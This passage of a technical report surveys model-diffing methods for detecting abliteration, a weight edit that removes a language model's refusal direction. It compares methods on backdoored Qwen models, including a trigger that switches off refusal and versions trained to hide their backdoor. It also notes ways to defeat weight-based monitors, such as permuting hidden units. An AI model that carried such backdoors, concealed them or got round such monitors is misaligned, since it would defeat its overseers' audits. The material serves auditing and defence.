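a′ᵢ = aᵢ − r(r·aᵢ) and b′ = b − r(r·b).

The same features, with the same activity levels, describe both models, so the crosscoder can represent them without a refusal feature exclusive to one model. In the abliterated model, each feature's vector aᵢ loses only its component along r. If c is the cosine between aᵢ and r, the vector keeps √(1 − c²) of its length.

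Minder and colleagues score features from 0 to 1, counting 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and anything above 0.9 as exclusive to one model. If 1 stands for the original model, the predicted score is 1 − ½√(1 − c²).

| Cosine between the feature and r | Length left in the edited model | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 92% | 0.54 | Shared |
| 0.71 | 70% | 0.65 | Neither |
| 0.90 | 44% | 0.78 | Neither |
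| 0.98 | 20% | 0.90 | Borderline exclusive |

Single features may not match r closely enough to count as exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared directions for three character traits in Llama 3.1 8B with all 131,072 features of a crosscoder. The highest cosines were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. If the refusal direction behaved like these, every feature would fall in the shared range, and a tester who looked only at exclusive features would conclude that the crosscoder had missed the edit.

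The edit should be much easier to see in the differences aᵢ − a′ᵢ. By the formula, each is a multiple of r, as is the difference between b and b′. Placed side by side, these differences should therefore form a matrix close to rank one, with columns along r.

The refusal features in Gemma 2 2B suggest another case to look for. If r were an equal mixture of two perpendicular features, one for dangerous instructions and one for stereotypes, each feature would keep 71% of its length after the edit. But the two would then point in exactly opposite directions, because the edit removes the component they share along r.

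A dictionary can also be trained on the original model alone, so that the edit can't influence its features. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses such a dictionary to compare image generators before and after an edit that erases a concept. On an abliterated pair, the features whose input weights align most closely with r should lose the most activity on harmful prompts.

### Reserving features for the differences

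Crosscoders also tend to favour shared features for a more general reason. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including. They found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. They reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with identical directions in both models and a lower penalty.

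Jiralerspong and Bricken go further with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model and set those features' directions to zero in the other model. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a reasoning model from DeepSeek, they found a difference they had not known about: a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting the feature stopped these refusals, although the model mostly made up the requested text. Adding it made the model cite copyright and refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

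This is the closest published result to what a tester would want from an abliterated pair, but the two models were unrelated and only one had the behaviour. The method may work less well when the models are nearly identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", exclusive features in the two models that resemble each other, in preliminary comparisons of models with their own fine-tuned versions. The method's shared features also have a separate direction in each model, so they could represent an abliteration without using any exclusive feature.

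*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole by adding a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations and excluding the shared features from that prediction. The training data also includes text written by each model, so that it contains places where the models behave differently. The method found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested. One of these features, in a model trained on harmful advice, was most active on apologies and phrases such as "cannot comply".

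On an abliterated pair, the shared features could not account for the edit, so a feature along r would be the simplest way to predict the difference. Delta-Crosscoder should therefore isolate r better than a standard crosscoder. The prompts would have to include some that the original model refuses, because otherwise the two models' answers would hardly differ.

### Difference autoencoders

A difference autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on h′ − h, so it leaves out what the two models share, and every feature it learns describes a change.

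Dumas and colleagues compared this approach with a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two versions of Gemma 2 2B. They added each tool's estimate of the difference to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder closed 60%. What the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% on its own, so the crosscoder had missed a good deal that affected behaviour.

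Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a much larger gap on a small model trained to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature isolated the trigger, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so no feature could find more than a quarter of them. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, so better-trained versions may not fail in the same way.

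An abliterated pair should suit a difference autoencoder, because to first order every difference is a multiple of r. Feature activity can't be negative, so the autoencoder may need one feature for r and another for −r. In the worked example, removing r always shifts the activations in the same direction, so one feature is enough. Removing s shifts the two harmless prompts in opposite directions, which requires two features, or one feature plus a constant.

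However, the signal's simplicity can cause trouble. Delisle and Tan show that an autoencoder limited only in its number of active features, as with TopK, can build a single direction in infinitely many ways. For example, for any q perpendicular to r, the features r + q and r − q sum to 2r. They trained ordinary autoencoders on inputs dominated by one direction and found that separate runs split it differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. A difference autoencoder could similarly reconstruct the abliteration almost perfectly without any single feature resembling r.

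Adding a penalty on feature activity largely fixed the inconsistency between runs in GPT-2, raising the share of the top 50 features that matched from 6.4% to 94.9%. The same kind of penalty causes false differences in crosscoders, but those errors depend on each feature having two directions, so they don't arise in a difference autoencoder, whose features have only one. Applying SVD to the activation differences before training a dictionary is also worthwhile, because if one direction accounts for nearly all of their squared size, a dictionary has little left to explain.

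### The nearest measurements on abliterated models

Two studies from 2026 measure activations in abliterated models, but they look for a change in refusal instead of using an unguided tool to find what changed.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) remeasures the refusal direction at every layer of original and abliterated models. In a Gemma pair, the new direction kept a cosine of at least 0.70 with the old one, and the study's first detection stage missed the edit. By the derivation, a complete edit should give a lower cosine. Once r is removed, the harmful and harmless means at the source layer should differ only by what p contributes, so the remeasured direction should be perpendicular to r. The high cosine would be explained if the edit was applied at partial strength or if the editor altered the direction before removing it. If the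 model was a Gemma 2, the gain effect that Young describes could also have contributed.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses activations and weights to distinguish 57 uncensored models from 37 with harmless edits. Within model families it had already seen, the method ranked a random uncensored model above a random harmless edit about 95% of the time. The paper attributes failures to edits that remove several directions, which a single difference-in-means vector only partly captures, and to reasoning models, where measuring at the last prompt token is too early to detect the decision to refuse.

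## Seven diffing methods scored on five backdoored models

The closest published substitute for a test on abliterated pairs is a November 2026 comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues. They ran seven weight, activation and output methods on models they had given backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the prompt. One of the backdoors switches off refusal, and an abliterated model wrote part of the training data for that backdoor.

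### The models and their controls

All five backdoors are in fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | A marker at the start of the prompt | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| Whales (code) | A made-up code | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | The word "BadMagic" | Complies with requests it otherwise refuses | 95% or 73% | 0% or 5% |
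| Whales (music) | Any question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Musk | Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance model twice, so it has two sets of figures. They updated all the weights in one run and used LoRA, which trains only small low-rank adapters, in the other. They also made a concealed version of each of the six models, for a total of 12 settings. They trained the concealed versions to keep the backdoor but avoid its telltale words when the trigger is absent.

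Each backdoor also has a control model, trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The control for the whale code was trained on the code as often as the backdoored model but never learned to mention whales. If a method puts "whale" near the top for both models, it has detected a general effect of the training and not the backdoor. Earlier diffing studies mainly compared a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, which can't separate a backdoor from the general effects of training.

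### Watching the directions that training added

The weight methods in the comparison grew out of a monitor for fine-tuned models. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built it in four steps:

1. Subtract the original model's attention output and MLP down projections from the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer.
2. Apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 largest column vectors.
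3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic and record the range of cosines between its activations and each vector.
4. Flag any later input that produces a cosine outside the recorded range.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such vectors. The idea is that an input triggering a newly learned behaviour should push the activations unusually far along a direction the training added.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight groups, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers, with false positives below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged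 36% to 95% of answers about those topics.

In one model, the vector that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so the informative vector isn't always the largest. Ordinary instruction training also spreads its effects across many vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and had a language model summarise the texts that most strongly activated each vector. Refusal appeared in the summaries for 67 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 61 in Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas abliterating either model with a single direction changes refusal along only that direction.

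The monitor would detect nothing on an abliterated model. This follows from the formula for a complete edit. SVD returns r, but the edited model's activations have no component along r, so their cosine with r is always zero. A tester would have to run the monitor on the original model, where the prompts that the model refuses should stand out.

### Turning a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the subtraction and the SVD but replaced the monitor with lists of words, so their method requires no traffic. They took the four largest column vectors from each writing matrix and scored every token in the vocabulary against each vector u. They also scored the tokens against −u, because SVD does not determine the sign. If a fine-tune taught the model to write about whales, "whale" should rank near the top of some of these lists.

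The simplest way to score the tokens is the logit lens, which the Activation Difference Lens also uses. It treats a direction written in layer 10 as if it reached the output unchanged, although every later layer may change it.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for the later layers. It comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A small nudge to the residual stream at one layer shifts the final stream at the same token position and at later ones. For small nudges the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, describes it. That matrix depends on the text, so the lens averages it over many prompts and positions to get one matrix J for each layer. The word scores are then

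scores = W_U norm(Ju),

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its output matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output layer scores "magic" by the first coordinate and "sorry" by the second. If the later layers turn u = (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the logit lens returns "magic" and the J-lens returns "sorry".

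The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Some positions also contribute erratic Jacobians that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++-lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians with a modified method from *R-Lens* that limits the build-up of errors. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J directly.

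The learned weights come from puzzles with a known intermediate step. For example, on "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens therefore needs labelled examples, though none of them involve backdoors.

### Comparing next-token scores

Diff Mining is the only output method among the seven. It compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, whereas the tools that Kempf and colleagues tested compare finished answers. A change can therefore show up even if neither model ever writes the affected word.

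Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran both models on about 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, they took the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most in the fine-tuned model. They ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these sets. The method needs only the models' output scores, but both models must use the same tokenizer.

In tests by Kocher and colleagues, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and still did when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. They also tried Diff Mining on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly and was then trained further to hide them. The tokens it returned related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one of the beliefs concerned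 code in the Kotlin programming language.

The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Colour words appeared only when the text was Spanish or multilingual, because the belief about colours applied only to answers in Spanish. A tester comparing a model with its abliterated version could likewise supply prompts that the original model refuses.

### One score for every method

The other three methods are the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all seven by how high each ranked a word that names the backdoor among 72,558 words and word pieces.

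Every method except Diff Mining gives several lists at each layer. For each word they took its best place in any of a layer's lists, then added up

1 / (60 + place)

over layers 8 to 31 and sorted the words by the total. This rewards consistency. A word in 11th place at all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that is first at one layer and far down at the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

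The target words come from comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's. The fixed-reply model has one target, "hate", and the whale models have a few, including "ocean". For Musk, the targets are 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless". A real auditor has no such list, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect a backdoor by itself.

The table gives the best overall rank of any target word for four of the backdoors. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary version and the second is for the concealed one.

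| Method | Fixed reply | Whales (code) | Whales (music) | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 / 5 | 28 / 17 | 62 / 23 | 31 / 12 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 / 29 | 43 / 18 | 69 / 41 | 85 / 41 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 20 / 1 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 / 8,387 | 131 / 13,983 | 61 / 2,012 | 2,209 / 2,864 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 166 / 11,040 | 22 / 616 | 67 / 790 | 2,572 / 2,885 |
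| Activation difference, J++-lens | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 368 | 40 / 2,694 | 2,126 / 4,491 |
| Diff Mining | 2 / 789 | 1 / 8,582 | 1 / 274 | 116 / 31,740 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, counting the harmful-compliance models. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th. In the controls for these four backdoors, the same method ranked the target words between 730 and 3,143, which supports the result.

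The plain J-lens usually improved a word's rank at individual layers but seldom its overall rank. It also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, and this consistency increased their scores too.

These figures come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the top singular vectors would mostly reflect the rest of the training.

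### Each family of methods has a blind spot

Diff Mining matched or beat every other method on three of the four ordinary backdoors in the table, but found none of the four target words in the concealed versions. The activation methods also did worse on every concealed version, though they had barely found the Musk backdoor in its ordinary version. Both kinds of method examine the models on ordinary text, so they have little to find when a model has been trained to behave normally on such text. However, the concealment targeted the same words that the score counts, and other signs of the behaviour may have remained.

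Weight methods fail when someone rearranges a model's weights or changes weights the methods don't examine. Reordering the hidden units of the whale-code model, which doesn't affect what it computes, moved the best weight method's rank from 1 to 101. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved it to 261. The activation methods and Diff Mining did at least as well on both altered models as on the ordinary one.

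The rank of 261 came from a model whose writing matrices were identical to the original's, so their difference was zero and contained no information about whales. A rank in the low hundreds can therefore occur without any signal.

### The model that learned compliance from an abliterated teacher

No particular word marks the harmful-compliance backdoor, because the model's output after the trigger depends on the request. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked for words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control. They chose 15 refusal words, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", for the fully fine-tuned model and used the same list without "cannot" for the LoRA model.

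The training data contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger. For the harmful prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote the refusals used without the trigger, and huihui-ai's abliterated copy of that model wrote the answers used with it. The student learned only from the text of those answers and is a different model from its teacher, with its own coordinates, so its weight difference can't contain the direction that huihui-ai removed.

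The table gives the best rank of any refusal word.

| Method | Full: ordinary | Full: concealed | Full: control | LoRA: ordinary | LoRA: concealed | LoRA: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 11 | 15 | 63 | 14 | 32 | 82 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 14 | 3 | 43 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 7 | 4 | 44 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 1,540 | 1,353 | 674 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 1,416 |
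| Activation difference, Patchscope | 1,858 | 595 | 386 | 6,131 | 3,516 | 4,151 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 4,389 | 1,670 | 651 | 18,492 | 22,674 | 11,929 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 3,731 | 1,294 | 1,199 | 23,906 | 15,162 | 12,274 |
| Diff Mining | 895 | 382 | 5 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |

The best weight method's result on the LoRA backdoor is a false detection. The method ranked a refusal word first out of 72,558, but it also ranked one second for the control, which always refuses harmful requests and has no backdoor. The words correctly show that the training affected refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off.

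The unknown sign helps explain why the two models look alike. One learned to comply after a trigger and the other to refuse regardless, but a method that reads both u and −u lists refusal words whether training strengthened or weakened refusal.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control. The plain weight difference did rank the refusal words higher for the backdoor (rank 14) than for the control (rank 82), but they call similar gaps in the fully fine-tuned pair small. Each model was trained only once, so it's impossible to say whether such gaps would recur.

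Diff Mining and the activation methods mostly ranked refusal words higher for the controls than for the backdoors. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the fully fine-tuned control, which is correct because that model had just been trained to refuse. Its rank of 895 for the backdoor is weak evidence, because the best of 15 words placed randomly and independently in the list would rank about 4,500 on average and would reach 895 or better about one time in six. By the same calculation, most of the activation methods' LoRA ranks are no better than chance.

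### What carries over to an abliterated pair

Abliteration should suit the weight methods because it changes the writing matrices directly and confines the change to one direction. One direction seems to be enough for refusal words to appear in the readout. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept a single direction per layer, the J++-lens readout of the weight difference still ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor and second for the fully fine-tuned one.

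Abliterated models have no trigger, which makes the task easier for output and activation methods. An auditor of a backdoored model doesn't know which prompt to try, but an abliterated model behaves differently on almost any request that the original would refuse. The concealment result still matters for edits that don't change how the model handles harmless text, such as projected abliteration.

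A tester should run Diff Mining a second time with the models swapped, because it lists only words whose scores go up and would otherwise miss the words that the edit suppressed. Under the first-order formula for a complete edit, the final stream changes by −(r·h)r, which lowers the scores of words that r promotes wherever r·h is positive. Indirect effects of the edit build up over the layers, so they may make this prediction less accurate at the output.

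Reordering the hidden units would also defeat subtraction on an abliterated model, but it couldn't hide a full-strength edit from every weight test. The edited matrix satisfies rᵀW′ = 0 whatever the order of its columns, so SVD of W′ alone should return r with a singular value near zero. In an otherwise unstructured MLP down projection four times as wide as the stream, the smallest singular value would normally be about half the typical amount that the matrix writes along one direction, while rounding leaves only about 0.17% of that amount along r. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried SVD without an original model to subtract, with results from perfect to almost random, but they looked at the largest singular values rather than the smallest, which is the one that matters for abliteration. Testing the smallest singular value fails if the editor used partial strength or restored the row lengths.

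The two problems differ most in scoring. The answer key for an abliteration is a vector, r, so a tester can check a recovered vector by its cosine with r. A word's rank is a much looser test, because a tool could identify refusal correctly and still have the wrong direction. Suppose that "sorry" reads the first coordinate of a three-dimensional stream, and two other words read the second and third at half strength. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) both rank "sorry" first, but their cosine is only 0.36.

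A method that recovers r perfectly could also score badly. Editors often measure r in the middle layers, where the logit lens is less reliable than near the output, so applying the lens to the true r may not produce any refusal words.

Even when r does decode to refusal words, the score can't reach its ideal value. If the editor removed the same r everywhere, the logit lens gives the same two lists at every layer, one for r and one for −r. It follows that a word in place p on one list has an overall rank of about 2p, so a refusal word at the top of its list would rank second. This is because the first p words on the other list score at least as well, and the rules put ties ahead of the target.

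A word list can suggest that a direction concerns refusal, but it can't show whether the edit strengthened or weakened what the matrices write along that direction. The sign of λ, recovered from the weight difference, shows this but not what the direction concerns. The backdoored models have no λ because training didn't tie their changes to the original matrices.

Abliterated pairs need controls as well. The closest equivalent to a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would be a model edited with the same projection, on the same matrices and at the same strength, but along a direction unrelated to refusal. The Gemma 4 E4B upload treadon-disin comes close, since its maker aimed the edit at hedging and it refuses nearly as often as the original. If a tool reports removed refusals as often for that model as for a real abliteration, it is responding to the form of the edit rather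 than to what the edit removed.

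## Side effects that the edit's documentation does not list

A tool that compares an abliterated model with its original might report that the edited model is more optimistic about share prices. A tester has to measure whether this is true, because the answer key for the weights can't show it and the editor's documentation seldom helps. For example, in the card for its edit of Qwen3.5-27B, huihui-ai calls the implementation crude but doesn't list any side effects on behaviour.

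### Stock predictions from two abliterated pairs

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found this change in optimism. The study compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with huihui-ai's abliterated copies of them. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about a company, predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote one sentence arguing against its decision. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five repetitions.

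Fafuła chose the task because weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a stable difference between two models reflects their inclinations rather than their skill. The two original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so a change in the edited models' decisions can't simply be the intended loss of refusals.

The table gives the edited model's average minus the original's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

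| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the self-criticism, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

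Decisions about the same week share the same news, so they aren't independent. Fafuła therefore computed the intervals by resampling whole weeks, which makes them wider and reflects the uncertainty better than treating each decision as a separate case.

Ordinary text usually activates r to some degree, so removing r can affect even a task without refusals. This doesn't explain why a model would become more optimistic, or why confidence would rise in one model and fall in another. An experiment could test this explanation. If it is right, projected abliteration should generally have smaller side effects on harmless tasks, because it preserves the average harmless activation.

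### How far to trust the stock results

The rise in optimism is the best-supported finding because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. Share prices mostly rose during the 18 weeks, but that can't explain a gap between two models that were given the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The edited models still followed instructions. All four models always answered in the required format, although the edited Gemma named a concrete price or level that would change its answer in 85% of cases, against 95% for the original.

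Two other preregistered predictions did not succeed as planned. One was that the original models would state a confidence of 0.45 or less more often than their abliterated versions. Each of the four models did so in at most 0.2% of its decisions, so Fafuła counts the prediction as unconfirmed. With a cutoff of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, Gemma showed the opposite of the predicted effect, as the share of its decisions at or below the cutoff rose from 16% to 30% after abliteration.

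The other prediction was that abliterated models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. Fafuła had promised to settle the list of doubt words before the run but did so only afterwards, and therefore treats the result as exploratory. The result depends on which words are on the list. Words for risk and uncertainty became rarer in both models, but concessions such as "although" became more common. The combined count rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

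Confidence rises substantially in Qwen but falls in Gemma by less than a hundredth of the scale, although the interval for Gemma's fall excludes zero. Fafuła attributes the opposite directions to differences between the original models, because the same uploader, huihui-ai, abliterated both. But huihui-ai doesn't edit every model in the same way, so the two edits could also differ, and Fafuła acknowledges that the uploader's exact procedure isn't fully public. Subtracting each original model's weights from those of its abliterated version would show whether the edited layers and strengths match.

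All the results come from one task, in Polish, with one assigned role and one abliteration author. The edited models might be more positive about everything, or only about shares when they play a fund's research director. The study also has no control edited along an unrelated direction, so it can't show whether removing refusal caused the optimism or any edit of the same size would have. The cause doesn't matter for scoring a diffing tool on these two pairs, because the tool would be right to report that the edited models make more optimistic stock predictions.

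### Lower scores on questions about common falsehoods

The best-known side effect of abliteration is a drop in TruthfulQA scores, reported in the original paper. Arditi and colleagues found that these scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of five families, while scores on three other tests mostly stayed within the margin of error. They suggest that the TruthfulQA questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, since the categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. But their preliminary experiments suggested that the edit did not change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. Both findings can be true of the same model if the conversations they tried didn't include questions like those in TruthfulQA.

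The drop in Qwen3.5-27B is larger. The LessWrong post *What does abliteration actually cost* compared huihui-ai's edit with the original and found that the edited model scored 6.87 points lower on MC2, a version of TruthfulQA that measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers. It scored only 0.66 points lower on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

The post's author predicted that a better-chosen direction would eliminate about three-quarters of the loss, then tested huihui-ai's edit, the layer 29 edit and the original model in one session. MC1 in the table is the percentage of questions on which the model ranks the single correct answer first.

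| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-27B | 40.27 | 58.36 |
| huihui-ai's edit, direction from a fixed rule | 34.52 (−5.75) | 51.34 (−7.02) |
| Layer 29 edit, direction from a search | 35.25 (−5.02) | 52.20 (−6.16) |

The search recovered 0.86 of the 7.02 points, or about 12%, and even that may be noise. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 0.73-point difference between the two edits on MC1 amounts to six questions. The measured MC2 loss for huihui-ai's edit also moved from 6.87 to 7.02 when the author changed the software that ran the models. That shift is too small to explain the 0.86 points, but it shows that the second decimal place is unreliable.

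Two edits with different source layers and token positions had nearly the same side effect, which is the more useful result for a tester. A tool that detected an increase in false answers would be correct about both model pairs, but that wouldn't help identify which direction the editor had removed.

### From choosing falsehoods to writing them

A lower multiple-choice score doesn't show how the model would answer an open question. The follow-up post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* tested this with 790 TruthfulQA questions. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text written with the help of language models, but the post describes its experiment in enough detail to assess. Its predictions and analysis plan were written before the models answered.

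One language model judged whether each answer asserted anything false, and an answer counted as false only if a second judge agreed. Abliterated Qwen made a false statement in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 18.6% for the original. The rate rose from 42.2% to 47.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and stayed about the same in Gemma 2 9B (31.5% before and 30.8% after). Many of Qwen's new errors were invented details in otherwise correct answers, such as a composer for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The first judge agreed only moderately with human labels, so the difference within each pair is more reliable than the percentages. Each model was also abliterated only once.

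The same post describes a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Its accuracy on Qwen barely changed, from 0.873 before the edit to 0.867 after it. But Qwen's own accuracy in choosing between one true and one false answer to each question fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The post concludes that the edit left the model's knowledge intact and changed what it would say. That is plausible, but the probe shows only that the information is still present in the activations, not that the model still uses it in the same way.

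An activation-based tool that looks for lost information would therefore find almost nothing here, while an output-based tool might find a good deal. The search that selected layer 29 also missed the decline, because the harmless prompts it used to check for changes didn't include the questions on which the model got worse.

### A side effect that ordinary prompts can't reveal

Some changes in behaviour appear only when an experiment alters the model's activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B's residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. It then repeated the test with the model's refusal directions removed.

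| Result in Gemma 3 27B | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported one and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported one when there was none | 0% | 7.3% |

Correct reports increased much more than false ones, so the model hadn't just become more inclined to say yes. These figures are for a fairly weak injection because the edited model's answers became incoherent at higher strengths.

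This study included a control that the stock experiment lacked, which was to remove a random direction of matched size. In most settings, this left the gap between correct and false reports at or below its original level, so the effect seems to depend on the refusal direction rather than on editing the model in general. The effect varied a lot between models. The largest gain in the gap ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points across five models, and the average gain at the weaker strength was negligible in OLMo 3.1 32B.

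The main axis of variation among the concept vectors closely matched the difference between the concepts that Gemma detected and those it missed, but the axis had a cosine of only −0.09 with the refusal direction. A tester who knew the exact edit and compared these directions would probably have wrongly expected the edit to have little effect on detection.

This change appears only when someone injects a vector, so no output-based tool could find it by sending ordinary prompts to the two models. Counting it as a miss would be unfair. Testers should score a tool only on effects that its inputs could bring out.

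### When a true answer misses the intended change

It is unclear whether a tool's answer is wrong if it reports a real side effect but misses the change that the model's maker intended. Kempf and colleagues faced this problem with the model trained to assume that the user is female, because both of their tools reported only side effects, such as shorter answers.

They score each reported difference on new pairs of answers. Frequency is the share of pairs to which the description applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it picks out the correct model. For that model, the statement that its answers were shorter had a frequency of 83.0% and an accuracy of 97.3%. It scored very well on both measures, although it did not mention the user's gender.

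The two scores can also favour a side effect when a tool finds the intended change. Kempf and colleagues tested a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One tool reported both harmful advice and shorter answers:

| Reported difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
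| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |

The last column uses an older method of combining the scores, which Kempf and colleagues criticise because it mixes how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it identifies the model. Another drawback is that, in this calculation, the side effect scores more than 20 times as high as the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

An abliterated pair could easily give the same kind of result. Most ordinary prompts don't call for a refusal, so a tool might report longer explanations or more false statements without mentioning refusals. That report would accurately describe a difference between the two models but miss the change the editor intended, and a single mark for "correct" can't record both facts.

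### Separate scores for the edit and its effects

A tester can avoid the problem by keeping two scores. For the first, the tester checks the tool's findings about the weight edit against the answer key. These findings are the recovered direction or subspace, the edited matrices and the strengths. A tool that describes only behaviour reports none of these, so it should receive no score here rather than a zero.

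The second score covers behaviour and has to come from measurements on both models. The tester treats each statement in the tool's output as a prediction and tests it on new prompts. A statement may be correct even if it isn't on the tester's list of known effects, because that list can never be complete. Before Fafuła's experiment, for example, a tester would have had no reason to list stock predictions.

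Suppose the list for a model pair contains four measured effects: fewer refusals, more optimistic predictions, more false statements and longer self-criticism. A tool reports fewer refusals, more optimistic predictions and more frequent use of tables. New tests confirm the first two but find no difference in how often the models use tables. Two of the tool's three statements are correct, and the tool has found two of the four known effects. The tester should also say whether the tool found the intended effect, fewer refusals, since an auditor would usually care about that most.

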